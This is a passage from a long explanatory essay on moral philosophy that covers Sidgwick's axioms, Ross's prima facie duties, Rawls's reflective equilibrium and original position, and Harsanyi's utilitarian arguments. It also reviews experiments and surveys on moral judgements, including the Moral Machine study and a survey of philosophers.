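Without such a connection, Sidgwick wrote, people have to admit "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in what seems reasonable to them. He did not think they should give up morality, since duty and self-interest usually agree. But when the two clearly conflict, people cannot use reason to choose between them, and they follow the stronger non-rational impulse.

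Sidgwick also considered accepting that virtue and self-interest coincide on the ground that ethics would otherwise be inconsistent. He suggested that if scientists accept some general propositions only because they are strongly disposed to and cannot make sense of the world otherwise, it is hard to forbid moralists to do the same. He left the question open. Zermelo later made a somewhat similar appeal to what mathematicians needed, but Sidgwick's case looks weaker, because whether anyone rewards the sailor after she drowns is a question of fact, and the need to make ethics consistent is poor evidence about it.

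### Duties that hold other things equal

Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick treated the common rules unfairly, mainly because he did not clearly grasp the idea of a prima facie duty, which W. D. Ross introduced in 1930. Such a duty always counts in favour of an action, but a stronger duty can outweigh it.

In Ross's example, you have promised to meet a friend, but on the way you come across the victims of an accident and ought to stop and help them. The promise still counts for something, which is why you should feel some compunction about breaking it and may owe your friend compensation. You can't act on both the duty to keep promises and the duty to help people here, but it is consistent to say that you have both. So Sidgwick was wrong if he thought the conflict proved one of the rules false as it stood.

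Hurka applies the same distinction to Sidgwick's axioms. If the axiom of benevolence means that one ought to promote everyone's good, other things equal, most people could accept it. Even those who think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others could accept it, because they can say that the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to promote everyone's good. But to establish utilitarianism, the axiom has to mean that one ought to promote everyone's good whatever other considerations there are, and many people reject that.

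Sidgwick claimed wide agreement. He thought that a "plain man", asked whether it would be right to seek his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, would say no without hesitation. Hurka points out that Sidgwick had not done a survey. Derek Parfit, who considered Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* the best book ever written on its subject, called the claim "simply false".

On expert agreement, Sidgwick named two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that people have a duty to promote the happiness of others, but that some ways of doing so, such as lying, are wrong. He did not accept a separate duty to pursue one's own happiness, and Sidgwick acknowledged this disagreement.

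The axiom of prudence also has critics. Parfit imagined that you wake up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had a long and very painful operation yesterday, or you will have a shorter and less painful one today. If it makes no difference when pain occurs, you should hope for the shorter operation. Parfit thought it reasonable to hope that the long one was already over.

Ross's idea does not answer all of Sidgwick's objections to the common rules. Hurka concedes that it does little to settle which promises are binding. Ross suggested that promises come with unstated conditions, so the farmer and her neighbour might have tacitly agreed that a visit from a fox would cancel the deal. But people can disagree about what counts as tacit agreement. If it is self-evident that one ought to keep promises, one might expect it to be clear what keeping them involves, as it is with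 circles. Hurka takes this objection seriously but thinks it applies to Sidgwick too. For example, the axiom of benevolence leaves it unclear whether to aim for the greatest total happiness or the greatest average, and whether doubling the length of a pleasure doubles its value.

Robert Shaver and Skelton defend Sidgwick by reading his axioms as holding only other things equal. On this reading, Sidgwick reaches utilitarianism by adding that no rival duty survives his test. Skelton cites Sidgwick's own statement that his argument shows benevolence to be one moral axiom but does not prove that it is "sole or supreme". Hurka answers that utilitarianism then depends on many chapters of argument against the common rules, so it isn't self-evident. He adds that if the axioms of prudence and benevolence both hold only other things equal, they don't contradict each other, and Sidgwick was wrong to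 despair about them.

Another reply is to read benevolence more narrowly, as requiring only that, when promoting good, one should not favour oneself. This reading is compatible with a strict duty not to kill or lie, and Kant could perhaps have accepted it. But it seems to conflict with the belief that parents may put their own children first. Sidgwick's explanation was that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them. That may well be true, though few parents would give it as their reason for putting their children first.

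The charge that Sidgwick applied a double standard is harder to answer. Skelton observes that anyone who accepts a duty of benevolence has to choose between total and average happiness, so the problem isn't unique to utilitarians. But he warns that this reply might only show that no moral intuition meets Sidgwick's conditions.

Sidgwick's one other argument was simply a report of what he found when he reflected. It seemed to him that "I ought to keep my promises" needed justification and the axiom of benevolence did not. Ross also reflected carefully, and the duty to keep promises, other things equal, seemed self-evident to him.

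### Disagreement between equals

The principles of at least one of the two men may still be self-evident. A self-evident statement need not be obvious, and Fanselow adds that in ethics self-interest can distort people's judgement. A person might therefore reject one because he has not properly understood it.

Sidgwick's commentators disagree about whether he thought self-evidence required agreement. On one reading, a statement has to meet all four of his conditions to be really self-evident. On another, which Skelton thinks has some support in the texts, clarity and careful reflection are enough for self-evidence, and consistency and agreement make a self-evident statement more certain. On this second reading, an axiom can be both self-evident and disputed.

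That leaves the question of what to believe when someone disputes a claim that seems self-evident. Suppose you judge at once that it would be wrong to push the man off the footbridge, and an equally thoughtful friend judges that it would be permissible. According to Fanselow, Richard Feldman thinks that people should suspend judgement when equals widely disagree, while Thomas Kelly thinks that disagreement gives you no good reason to change your view. Fanselow defends a weaker principle than Feldman's, on which you need some reason for your belief besides the belief itself once you know that an equal disagrees.

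Even this would cause problems for every moral axiom that philosophers have proposed. Many able philosophers deny that one ought always to aim at the general good. Ross's duties are more modest, but they are disputed too. If a lie would do exactly as much good as the truth and no other duty is at stake, Ross holds that you ought to tell the truth, while a utilitarian has to say that it makes no difference which you do. J. L. Mackie, who held that no moral claims are true, would not even have agreed that it is wrong to take pleasure in someone else's pain.

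One could reply that the people who disagree are not really equals, and Fanselow accepts this in some cases. For example, one could reasonably discount an intelligent, well-informed man's opinion of how to treat women if he persists in making demeaning comments about them. It is much harder to dismiss Jonathan Dancy, who rejects Ross's duties because he doubts that the concept of a prima facie duty makes sense.

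If Fanselow is right, moral axioms may still be self-evident, but people who know about the disagreement cannot rely on them without further support. That support has to come from other beliefs, which are also open to dispute. He therefore favours the method of reflective equilibrium, in which beliefs support one another.

This need not rule out moral axioms, because they can have other support, as the axiom of choice did. Sidgwick argued that utilitarianism explains why the common moral rules are mostly good ones and helps to settle the cases they leave unclear. But a critic can reply that utilitarianism gives the wrong answer in the footbridge case, and the two sides would then have to decide how much each point counts.

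Kelly disputes the agreement condition, and is presumably as good a judge of such matters as most people who accept it. So by the condition's own standard, anyone who believes it only because it seems self-evident should be neutral about it. Sidgwick at least had an argument for it. Roger Crisp, who has also written about Sidgwick, takes the condition seriously and concludes that little moral knowledge survives it. On that view, the farmer may be right that a hen's pain counts as much as an equal human pain, but she does not know it as long as equally good judges deny it.

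## Rawls and Harsanyi: fixing moral premises, then changing one

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, the method that Fanselow favours for supporting disputed moral beliefs. It is close to Russell's way of judging axioms by their consequences. But few moral consequences are as secure as two and two making four, so people who use the method may have to revise the consequences as well as the axioms.

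Rawls used it to defend principles of justice that protect the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a very similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. They disagreed about only a few premises, so it is fairly easy to see how each one affects the conclusion.

### Fitting principles to judgements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and one that philosophers use far more often than they endorse it by name. In outline, a person who follows it does this:

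1. She collects her considered judgements, the ones she made under good conditions for judging.
2. She looks for principles that would account for them.
3. She works out where the principles and the judgements conflict.
4. She settles each conflict by revising one or the other, and goes back to step 3 until nothing conflicts.
5. She widens the test to rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant facts and theories, revising again as she goes.

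Rawls calls a judgement "considered" if the person making it wants to get the answer right, is calm and reasonably well informed, has nothing to gain or lose, and feels confident. A farmer deciding how much her hens matter when she has a vet's bill to pay does not qualify, because she has money at stake. A considered judgement can concern a single case or a general rule. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt 2022) quotes Rawls's own example, Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. Rawls called such convictions provisional fixed points.

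The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote several influential papers on trolley cases, once carried out a revision of this kind in print. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses a small part of her problem, which consists of three judgements and a principle:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
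- A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley.
- Principle: a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The principle accounts for the judgements about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids the bystander to use the switch. One solution is to revise the principle to forbid only killing someone as a means of saving the others. The judge needs the execution to calm the rioters, and the man on the bridge stops the trolley with his body. But the death of the workman on the side track is not a means of saving the five, since they would be just as safe if he jumped clear. The new principle therefore fits all three judgements.

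Thomson had long accepted that the bystander may use the switch, but in 2008 she gave up that judgement. She imagined that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. She thought that morality does not require him to do so, but that if he would not make that sacrifice, he must not impose it on the workman. She concluded that he must also leave the switch alone in the original case, where he cannot sacrifice himself.

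A person who only matches principles to her initial judgements, making small repairs, reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. Rawls wanted a wide one, in which she has also considered every plausible principle and the arguments for it. He doubted that anyone could get that far, and he compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals. The wide test also includes facts. For example, brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people think about pushing the man than when they think about the switch. If she concluded from this that her verdict about the bridge was mere squeamishness, she would have less reason to accept either principle.

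Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added that a background theory lends extra support only if people have some reason to believe it apart from the judgements in question. If the farmer believes hens feel nothing only because she is sure there is nothing wrong with cages, she can't use that belief to defend the cages.

### Does it only tidy up prejudices?

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. If she starts with prejudices and makes them consistent, she may end up with only a coherent fiction.

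Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggests that pushing a man to his death in the footbridge case seems worse than flicking a switch because for millions of years our ancestors could kill each other by pushing, while switches are too recent to have shaped our emotions. He sees no moral importance in how long a method of killing has been available. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman also found in 2015 that the order and wording of questions affected professional philosophers' moral judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

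Defenders of the method answer that people should consider arguments like Singer's in step 5. If his argument persuades them, they can discount the judgement about the bridge, and they can correct for the effects of order once they know about them. Singer replies that a method that can accommodate any objection is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, admits that this is largely correct. But he thinks the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified before the process starts, or leaving any class out of it.

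Rawls thought that Sidgwick had used reflective equilibrium, and Singer denied it in 1974. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, sides with Singer and goes further, arguing that Sidgwick did not treat the judgements of ordinary morality as evidence for utilitarianism. If so, a utilitarian who follows Sidgwick can accept that nearly everyone would refuse to push the man off the bridge without revising the theory. A follower of Rawls would have to count that refusal against the theory or explain it away, as Singer does. Reflective equilibrium therefore does constrain a moral theory, though people who disagree about the bridge may disagree about the method for the same reasons.

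Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argue that the method can go wrong even if a person follows it perfectly. They imagine someone who calmly and confidently believes that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Her belief meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement, and she could keep it by adjusting all her other beliefs to fit it. They contrast her with a biologist who begins with baseless assumptions about fruit flies but will have to correct them if he uses the best scientific methods.

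Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that if such a belief did survive a properly wide test, the person holding it could explain why it had only seemed absurd, as physicists can with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. They also think it is extremely unlikely to survive, because that person would have to answer every argument from human rights or the golden rule, and it is hard to think of even one argument for the belief whose premises anyone would find credible.

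The second reply seems right about nearly everyone, because most people have many other beliefs that count against random killing. But Kelly and McGrath could stipulate that their character has none of them, and then only other people's arguments could change her mind. The biologist is in a better position, because the flies' behavior doesn't depend on what he believes. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that if the belief did end up in someone's wide equilibrium, it would be reasonable for her to hold it, though others could still reach a different equilibrium and act on that.

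Kelly and McGrath conclude that only judgements that are already justified should enter reflective equilibrium, so something else has to justify them. They also think Rawls's conditions can exclude too much. A black woman's belief that people should not count for less because they are black is bound up with her own interests, so she might have to leave it out. Rechnitzer and Schmidt consider this a harsh reading of Rawls, but they would drop his conditions anyway and let the later steps deal with bad judgements.

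### Would everyone reach the same equilibrium?

Rawls asked whether different people would end up with the same principles but declined to guess. Researchers have since used simulations to try to find out.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model in which a simulated person has commitments (statements she accepts) and a theory (a set of principles). A program scores each combination on three things: how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments are to the ones she started with. A theory is systematic if a lot follows from a few principles. The total is

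score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The program finds the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and alternates until nothing changes. In a test with 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the runs ended in the highest-scoring state available.

There can be more than one such state. In one example, two contradictory principles fit the starting commitments equally well, so the program has to break the tie at random. Two people who began with the same judgements and the same weights could therefore adopt contradictory principles without either of them making a mistake. How conservative reflective equilibrium is in the model depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. Critics often call the method too conservative, but Beisbart and colleagues point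 out that nobody had specified the weights.

Freivogel ran the trolley example through this model with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The program kept the principle and dropped the judgement about the switch, as Thomson had. But it had only four statements, so it could not have found the principle about killing someone as a means.

He then generated thousands of random problems, each with seven statements and a few arguments connecting them, and gave each problem to two simulated people with different starting commitments. In 2,444 of these pairs, both people reached exactly one full equilibrium, meaning a top-scoring state in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Only 648 of those pairs, about 27 per cent, reached the same one. But the process did bring people closer, as the share of pairs with compatible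 commitments, which one person could hold together without contradiction, rose from 7 per cent to 31 per cent.

Freivogel also tested the charge that the method can justify anything, by trying every possible set of starting commitments on 30 problems. On a typical problem, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. Most combinations of beliefs therefore never came out as justified. Still, for every statement, some equilibria included it and others included its negation.

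Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement with a different simulation. The simulated people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone proposes a new thought experiment. Each has a rule made up of a model case and a limit on how much other cases can differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the model case or change the limit. Ten people who started with different rules reached close to ten different equilibria on average.

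Even people who began with the same rule and the same intuitions could come to disagree, because each conflict gave them another chance to respond differently. The more intuitions they had, the more they diverged. They converged well only if they also considered the cases in the same order, ranked their features the same way and tended to resolve conflicts the same way, which real people are unlikely to do.

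This probably makes agreement look harder than it is, since nobody in the model can reopen a case once she has decided it. The people in both models also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would help a great deal, and give the example of judges, who have to follow earlier rulings. When people do agree after careful reflection, it may be in large part because they have talked to each other.

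### Choosing principles without knowing who you are

Rawls looked for conditions under which a choice of principles of justice would be fair, rather than deriving the principles directly from judgements about particular cases. He thought people might agree more readily on the conditions. The result was the original position, an imaginary meeting at which people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims in life, so nobody can propose a principle because it suits people like herself.

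The veil reflects a considered judgement that nobody deserves to do better in life because of the family or the talents she was born with. Rawls also went back and forth between the set-up and its results. If the principles that people would choose conflicted with his firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, he could change either the set-up or the convictions. He said openly that he wanted to define the original position so as to get the desired solution, and he conjectured that for every traditional theory of justice there is some version of the initial situation that would lead people to choose it. So the meeting does not prove anything by itself. Its authority depends on how well the whole package fits together. (In his later work Rawls hoped that people with different moral outlooks would accept the same political principles for their own reasons, which he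 called an overlapping consensus.)

Rawls argued that people in this position would first guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, and then fair equality of opportunity. Beyond that, they would allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group. He measured how well off people are by their share of primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. He did not think a theory of justice should compare people's happiness.

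Harsanyi had published his own version in 1953. He asked which society a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's tastes and circumstances. He assumed that a rational person would choose the society with the highest expected well-being, which is the sum of each possible level of well-being multiplied by its probability. With equal chances, expected well-being equals average well-being. If the population is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest total, so Harsanyi arrived at utilitarianism.

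Suppose there are two possible societies, each with three groups of equal size. In society P the groups have well-being of 2, 12 and 16. In society Q they have 5, 7 and 9. The average is 10 in P and 7 in Q, so Harsanyi would choose P. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off would choose Q, where the lowest level is 5 instead of 2. (Rawls himself would want to know about the groups' liberties and incomes before saying anything.)

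Both rules ignore a lot. If the worst-off group in P sank to −6, a life with far more misery than happiness, P would still have a higher average than Q. Protecting the worst-off would still mean choosing Q if the two luckier groups in P rose to a thousand each, or if the unlucky group were one person in a million.

Harsanyi thought maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible, was irrational. In a 1975 paper he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and a very good one in Chicago. She has to fly to take the Chicago job, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York. In his view, anyone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

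Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule for everyday decisions and said he had never meant it for them. He thought the original position was different because people there have no basis for estimating probabilities and are choosing once, for their whole lives and their descendants' lives. His principles would secure them a decent life, so they have little need to gamble for more, and under utilitarianism they might turn out to be serfs.

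Much of the dispute is therefore about probabilities. Harsanyi held that if a person has no reason to think one position more likely than another, she should treat them as equally likely. Rawls refused to let a decision this important rest on that assumption. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate an average expectation, but this is not enough to establish maximin, because a person could, for example, give some weight to the best outcome as well as the worst. Rawls also needed the claims about serfdom and a decent minimum, which are much less abstract than the veil and depend partly on facts about how utilitarian societies would turn out.

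### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published another argument for utilitarianism, which doesn't need a veil. It builds on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance. They showed that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If Ann is indifferent between a certain holiday in Wales and a coin toss between Rome and staying at home, then Wales is halfway between the other two in utility. One of the axioms is that if a person considers two prizes equally good, replacing one with the other in a lottery makes no difference to her.

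Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy these axioms.
- The preferences of society, or of a moral observer judging on its behalf, also satisfy them.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

Society must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, *W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *aₙUₙ*, possibly with a constant added.

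A case with two people shows why the premises rule out a preference for equality. Suppose Ann has a utility of 10 and Bob 0, and society considers the reverse equally good. By the axiom about swapping prizes, a coin toss between these two outcomes is as good as either. The toss gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 5 each, so both are indifferent between it and a guaranteed 5. The last premise then requires society to be indifferent too. So 5 for each is no better than 10 for one and 0 for the other.

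The theorem does not establish that everyone counts equally, since it allows one person's weight to be a hundred times another's, or even negative. Ruling out negative and zero weights requires a stronger version of the last premise, under which society prefers a lottery if someone prefers it and nobody objects. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality and a way of comparing one person's utility with another's. So equal weights follow only if the equality axiom, or something very like it, is among the premises.

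In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about society's preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a kidney, there is only one, and it would be equally good for either of them to get it. Harsanyi's premises then imply that giving it to Ann is as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted that individuals should obey the axiom about swapping prizes but saw no reason why society should.

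Harsanyi answered that people who decide on behalf of others are not exempt from the rules of rational choice. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives a more conciliatory reply. Broome argues that losing a fair toss is not the same outcome for Bob as never having had a chance, since in the second case someone has also treated him unfairly. If the description of each outcome includes any unfairness, the coin toss can be better without violating the axioms. But this makes the axioms harder to test. If people can redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference seems to violate the axioms, they can make almost any preference fit, and someone who wanted to know whether fairness matters would have to settle that before applying the theorem.

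Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. A utilitarian adds up well-being, while Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences between lotteries, and his premises don't connect those utilities to amounts of well-being. Suppose the figures for P and Q measure well-being, and that people facing risks care much more about avoiding low levels than about reaching high ones. Their utility might then be 1 − 1/*w*, where *w* is well-being. Average utility is about 0.78 in P and 0.85 in Q. A society that satisfied all of Harsanyi's premises, with equal weights, would now choose Q, even though P has more total well-being.

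One reply is that this objection assumes too much about well-being. Sen and Weymark assume there is a fact about whether the step from 2 to 5 is as large as the step from 9 to 12, apart from how people weigh such steps when they take risks. Hilary Greaves (2017) argues that the ordinary notion of well-being was never that precise. If she is right, using preferences about risk to fix the scale is a reasonable way to make it precise, and no one could coherently ask more of Harsanyi. This is a fair defence, but it makes his conclusion less striking, because someone who wants to give priority to the worst-off can often express that by using a different scale, and nothing in the theorem is a reason for her to give up that priority.

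### Experiments with a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about what people would choose behind a veil. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested such claims in the laboratory with students, usually in groups of five. The students learned about four principles for distributing income, then discussed them and tried to agree unanimously on one. They knew that the principle would determine the incomes paid out, but none of them knew which income they would get. After the decision, the experimenters assigned the incomes at random. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters also picked the distribution at random.

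The principles give these results for societies P and Q, if the numbers stand for incomes:

| Principle | Choice between P (2, 12, 16) and Q (5, 7, 9) |
|---|---|
| Make the lowest income as high as possible | Q |
| Make the average income as high as possible | P |
| Make the average as high as possible, but with a guaranteed floor | P if the floor is 2 or less, Q if it is between 3 and 5 |
| Make the average as high as possible, but with a limit on the gap between top and bottom | P if the limit is 14 or more, Q if it is between 4 and 13 |

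Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* that every group in one of these studies reached agreement. Of the 27 groups, 25 chose the highest average with a floor, as did 109 of the 149 individuals.

This is awkward for both Rawls and Harsanyi, though perhaps less so for Rawls. He had discussed a principle of this kind in his book and suspected that people deciding how high to set the floor would rely on his own principle without noticing. The groups had to name a figure, and as the table shows, that figure can determine the outcome. The experiment was also a mild version of the original position, since the students knew their own values and talents and risked nothing worse than a disappointing payment.

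In a later experiment, Traub and colleagues asked students in Hannover to rank twelve income distributions. Some ranked them from behind a veil, with an equal chance of each income, and others as a neutral planner whose own pay was not at stake. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that, on average, the two favourites in both conditions were the distributions with the highest minimum, 35,000. The distribution with by far the highest average, 64,000, ranked low, presumably because one person in five would get nothing. But students behind the veil also tended to rank a guaranteed 30,000 for everyone below incomes spread evenly from 20,000 to 40,000. Maximin favours the guaranteed income, and so does Harsanyi's approach if an extra thousand is worth less to someone who is richer. Perhaps some students just liked the chance of getting 40,000.

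A veil seems to make people less envious. Beckman and colleagues had students in four countries vote on whether to raise some people's pay while lowering nobody's. Behind a veil, the students rejected such improvements about 10 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 5.4 per cent in Taiwan to 20 per cent in Russia. When they knew their own positions, the highest rate was 28 per cent, in China.

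It is less clear that people behind a veil are making a moral judgement. Amiel and colleagues asked students to compare incomes in an imaginary country with five regions. Some imagined they would be assigned to a region at random, and others judged as outsiders. Except among students in Israel, the outsiders were generally more likely to approve of transfers from richer regions to poorer ones. Bosmans and Schokkaert found a similar difference when they asked students to compare two firms' pay. Only 10 to 13 per cent of their respondents gave answers that fit the axioms of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi's argument depends.

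A survey of 300 people in the Barcelona area found the same kind of gap in decisions about health care. People choosing treatments for others cared more about preventing deaths than people choosing from behind a veil. Rawls and Harsanyi could both reply that they were describing rational people, not typical ones. But they also assumed that choosing for yourself without knowing who you are is a good substitute for judging impartially, and many people in these studies answered the two questions differently.

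## What surveys find when people are asked about moral rules and axioms

Sidgwick thought that people agree about keeping promises only until someone raises the hard cases. Researchers have since asked millions of people about moral principles, from very broad rules to axioms precise enough to test with five numbers. The results mostly support him, since people tend to agree most on the vaguest rules.

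### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for rules that every society approves of. In their theory, morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. From this they derived seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted no society would consider bad: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property.

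They tested this on 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, written by anthropologists who had lived in 60 societies around the world. Coders decided whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who admire open stealing because it shows that the thief is not afraid of anyone. Even there, seven other paragraphs reported that people ought to respect property.

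The coders found approval of respecting property in 54 of the societies, helping kin in 47, bravery in 32 and dividing disputed resources in only 9. The last figure is low partly because they counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a conflict, and left out general praise of sharing. A society may also care about a rule that is missing from its record, since the anthropologists were mostly writing about other things, and the coders tended to find more of the rules in societies with more paragraphs to code. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later used a computer to search ethnographies of 256 societies for words associated with the seven rules, and again found most of the rules in most societies.

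The coding method makes the nearly perfect score less surprising. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and a writer who disapproves of someone's loyalty to his family will usually call it something else, such as nepotism.

The broad categories also hide a good deal of disagreement. Almost every society respected property, but Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied in who could own things and what they could own, which sometimes included other people. In a published comment on the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. Both players favoured fairness, but the one who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide them equally.

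The coders also recorded only whether a society approved of each rule, not how it ranked that rule against others. Seven rules can be put in 5,040 different orders, so all 60 societies could approve of all seven without any two ranking them alike. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of differing rankings. Confucius held that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men presumably approved of honouring one's father and disapproved of stealing.

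Curry and colleagues could not measure these rankings, but their impression was that societies differed on whether family came before the group and whether revenge came before keeping the peace. If so, people share something like a list of Ross's duties, each of which holds other things being equal. Such a list yields a verdict only when the duties on it don't conflict, and people rarely need help with those cases.

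### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) studied how people rank moral considerations by having them choose between two possible crashes in an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one round, for example, the car might kill either two elderly pedestrians or a child in the back seat. The researchers varied the victims' number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status, as well as factors such as whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and estimated how much each difference affected players' choices. They collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

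Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included much of Latin America as well as France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than the other two. Players from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status people.

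These were mostly differences of degree, but such differences can still lead people to different verdicts. Two people may both prefer to save the young, other things equal, and still disagree about whether to save one child or two pensioners.

Critics have pointed out that the players were volunteers, and disproportionately young men. A more serious problem is that the game forced them to choose, so someone who thought a car should ignore social status had no way to say so. In a 2020 reply, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating the potential victims equally, and most people chose it for differences such as sex and social status. So at least some of the preferences in the original data may be ones people would rather not act on.

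Trolley cases show a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes a study in 42 countries that used the switch, the footbridge and a third case. In the third case, the side track loops back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man on the loop. People in every country ranked the three cases in the same order of acceptability, but people in Eastern countries were less willing than those in Western countries to accept the sacrifice. A person in Tokyo and a person in Toronto might therefore agree that pushing the man is worse than using the switch, but disagree about whether to use the switch.

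### Particular behaviours, and what philosophers think

People disagree much more when researchers ask about particular behaviours. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries about eight of them. In the median country, 78 per cent of people called extramarital affairs morally unacceptable, but only 14 per cent said this of contraception. The figure for homosexuality was 59 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in Spain to 98 per cent in Ghana.

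Opinions also change over time. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) uses repeated surveys from 94 societies to track attitudes to issues such as extramarital sex, the death penalty and hitting children as a punishment. The estimates are noisy because some societies have been surveyed only twice. If most people in a country approve of hitting children in one decade and disapprove in another, and the relevant facts have not changed, the majority was wrong at least once, assuming there is a right answer.

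Answers like these also depend on factual beliefs. Schokkaert and Tarroux give an example from Germany in the 1990s, where Eastern Germans wanted the state to reduce inequality by more than Western Germans did. The surveys also asked people what they thought various jobs paid and what those jobs should pay. The two groups wanted about the same amount of inequality, but the Easterners believed there was more of it to begin with. Their greater demand for redistribution therefore reflected this belief rather than a stronger preference for equality formed under forty years of communism.

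One might expect philosophers, who think about moral premises for a living, to agree more than the public. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 of them in 2020 and published the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of those who answered, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and 26 per cent leaned the other way. But no theory of what is right had a majority:

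| Theory | Starting point | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | What a person of good character would do | 37% |
| Deontology | Duties that can forbid an act even when it would do the most good | 32% |
| Consequentialism | The value of an act's results | 31% |

(Some people chose more than one.) Most philosophers think that moral questions have right answers, but none of these theories is favoured by a majority. They agreed somewhat more about the footbridge, where 56 per cent would not push the man and 22 per cent would.

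### Testing an axiom with five numbers

The most carefully surveyed moral axioms come from economics. Economists who measure inequality usually assume the transfer principle: moving some income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the giver does not end up poorer than the receiver. In the welfare version, such a transfer makes the community better off. Another common axiom is monotonicity: if one person's income rises and nobody else's changes, the community is better off.

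Amiel and Cowell (1999) wanted to know whether other people share these assumptions, or whether the economist's idea of inequality is "perpetuated through serial brainwashing" in the way the subject is taught. They presented 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv with an imaginary country called Alfaland, where people are identical except for their incomes. The students had to decide which of two programmes would make the community better off. In one case the incomes were:

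- Programme A: 1, 4, 7, 10, 13
- Programme B: 1, 5, 6, 10, 13

Moving one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4 turns A into B, so anyone who accepts the transfer principle should choose B. After a series of such cases, the students read each axiom in words and could go back and change their earlier answers, though few did. Schokkaert and Tarroux report how many agreed with each axiom:

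| Axiom | In numbers | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 54% | 55% |
| Transfer principle | 47% | 33% |

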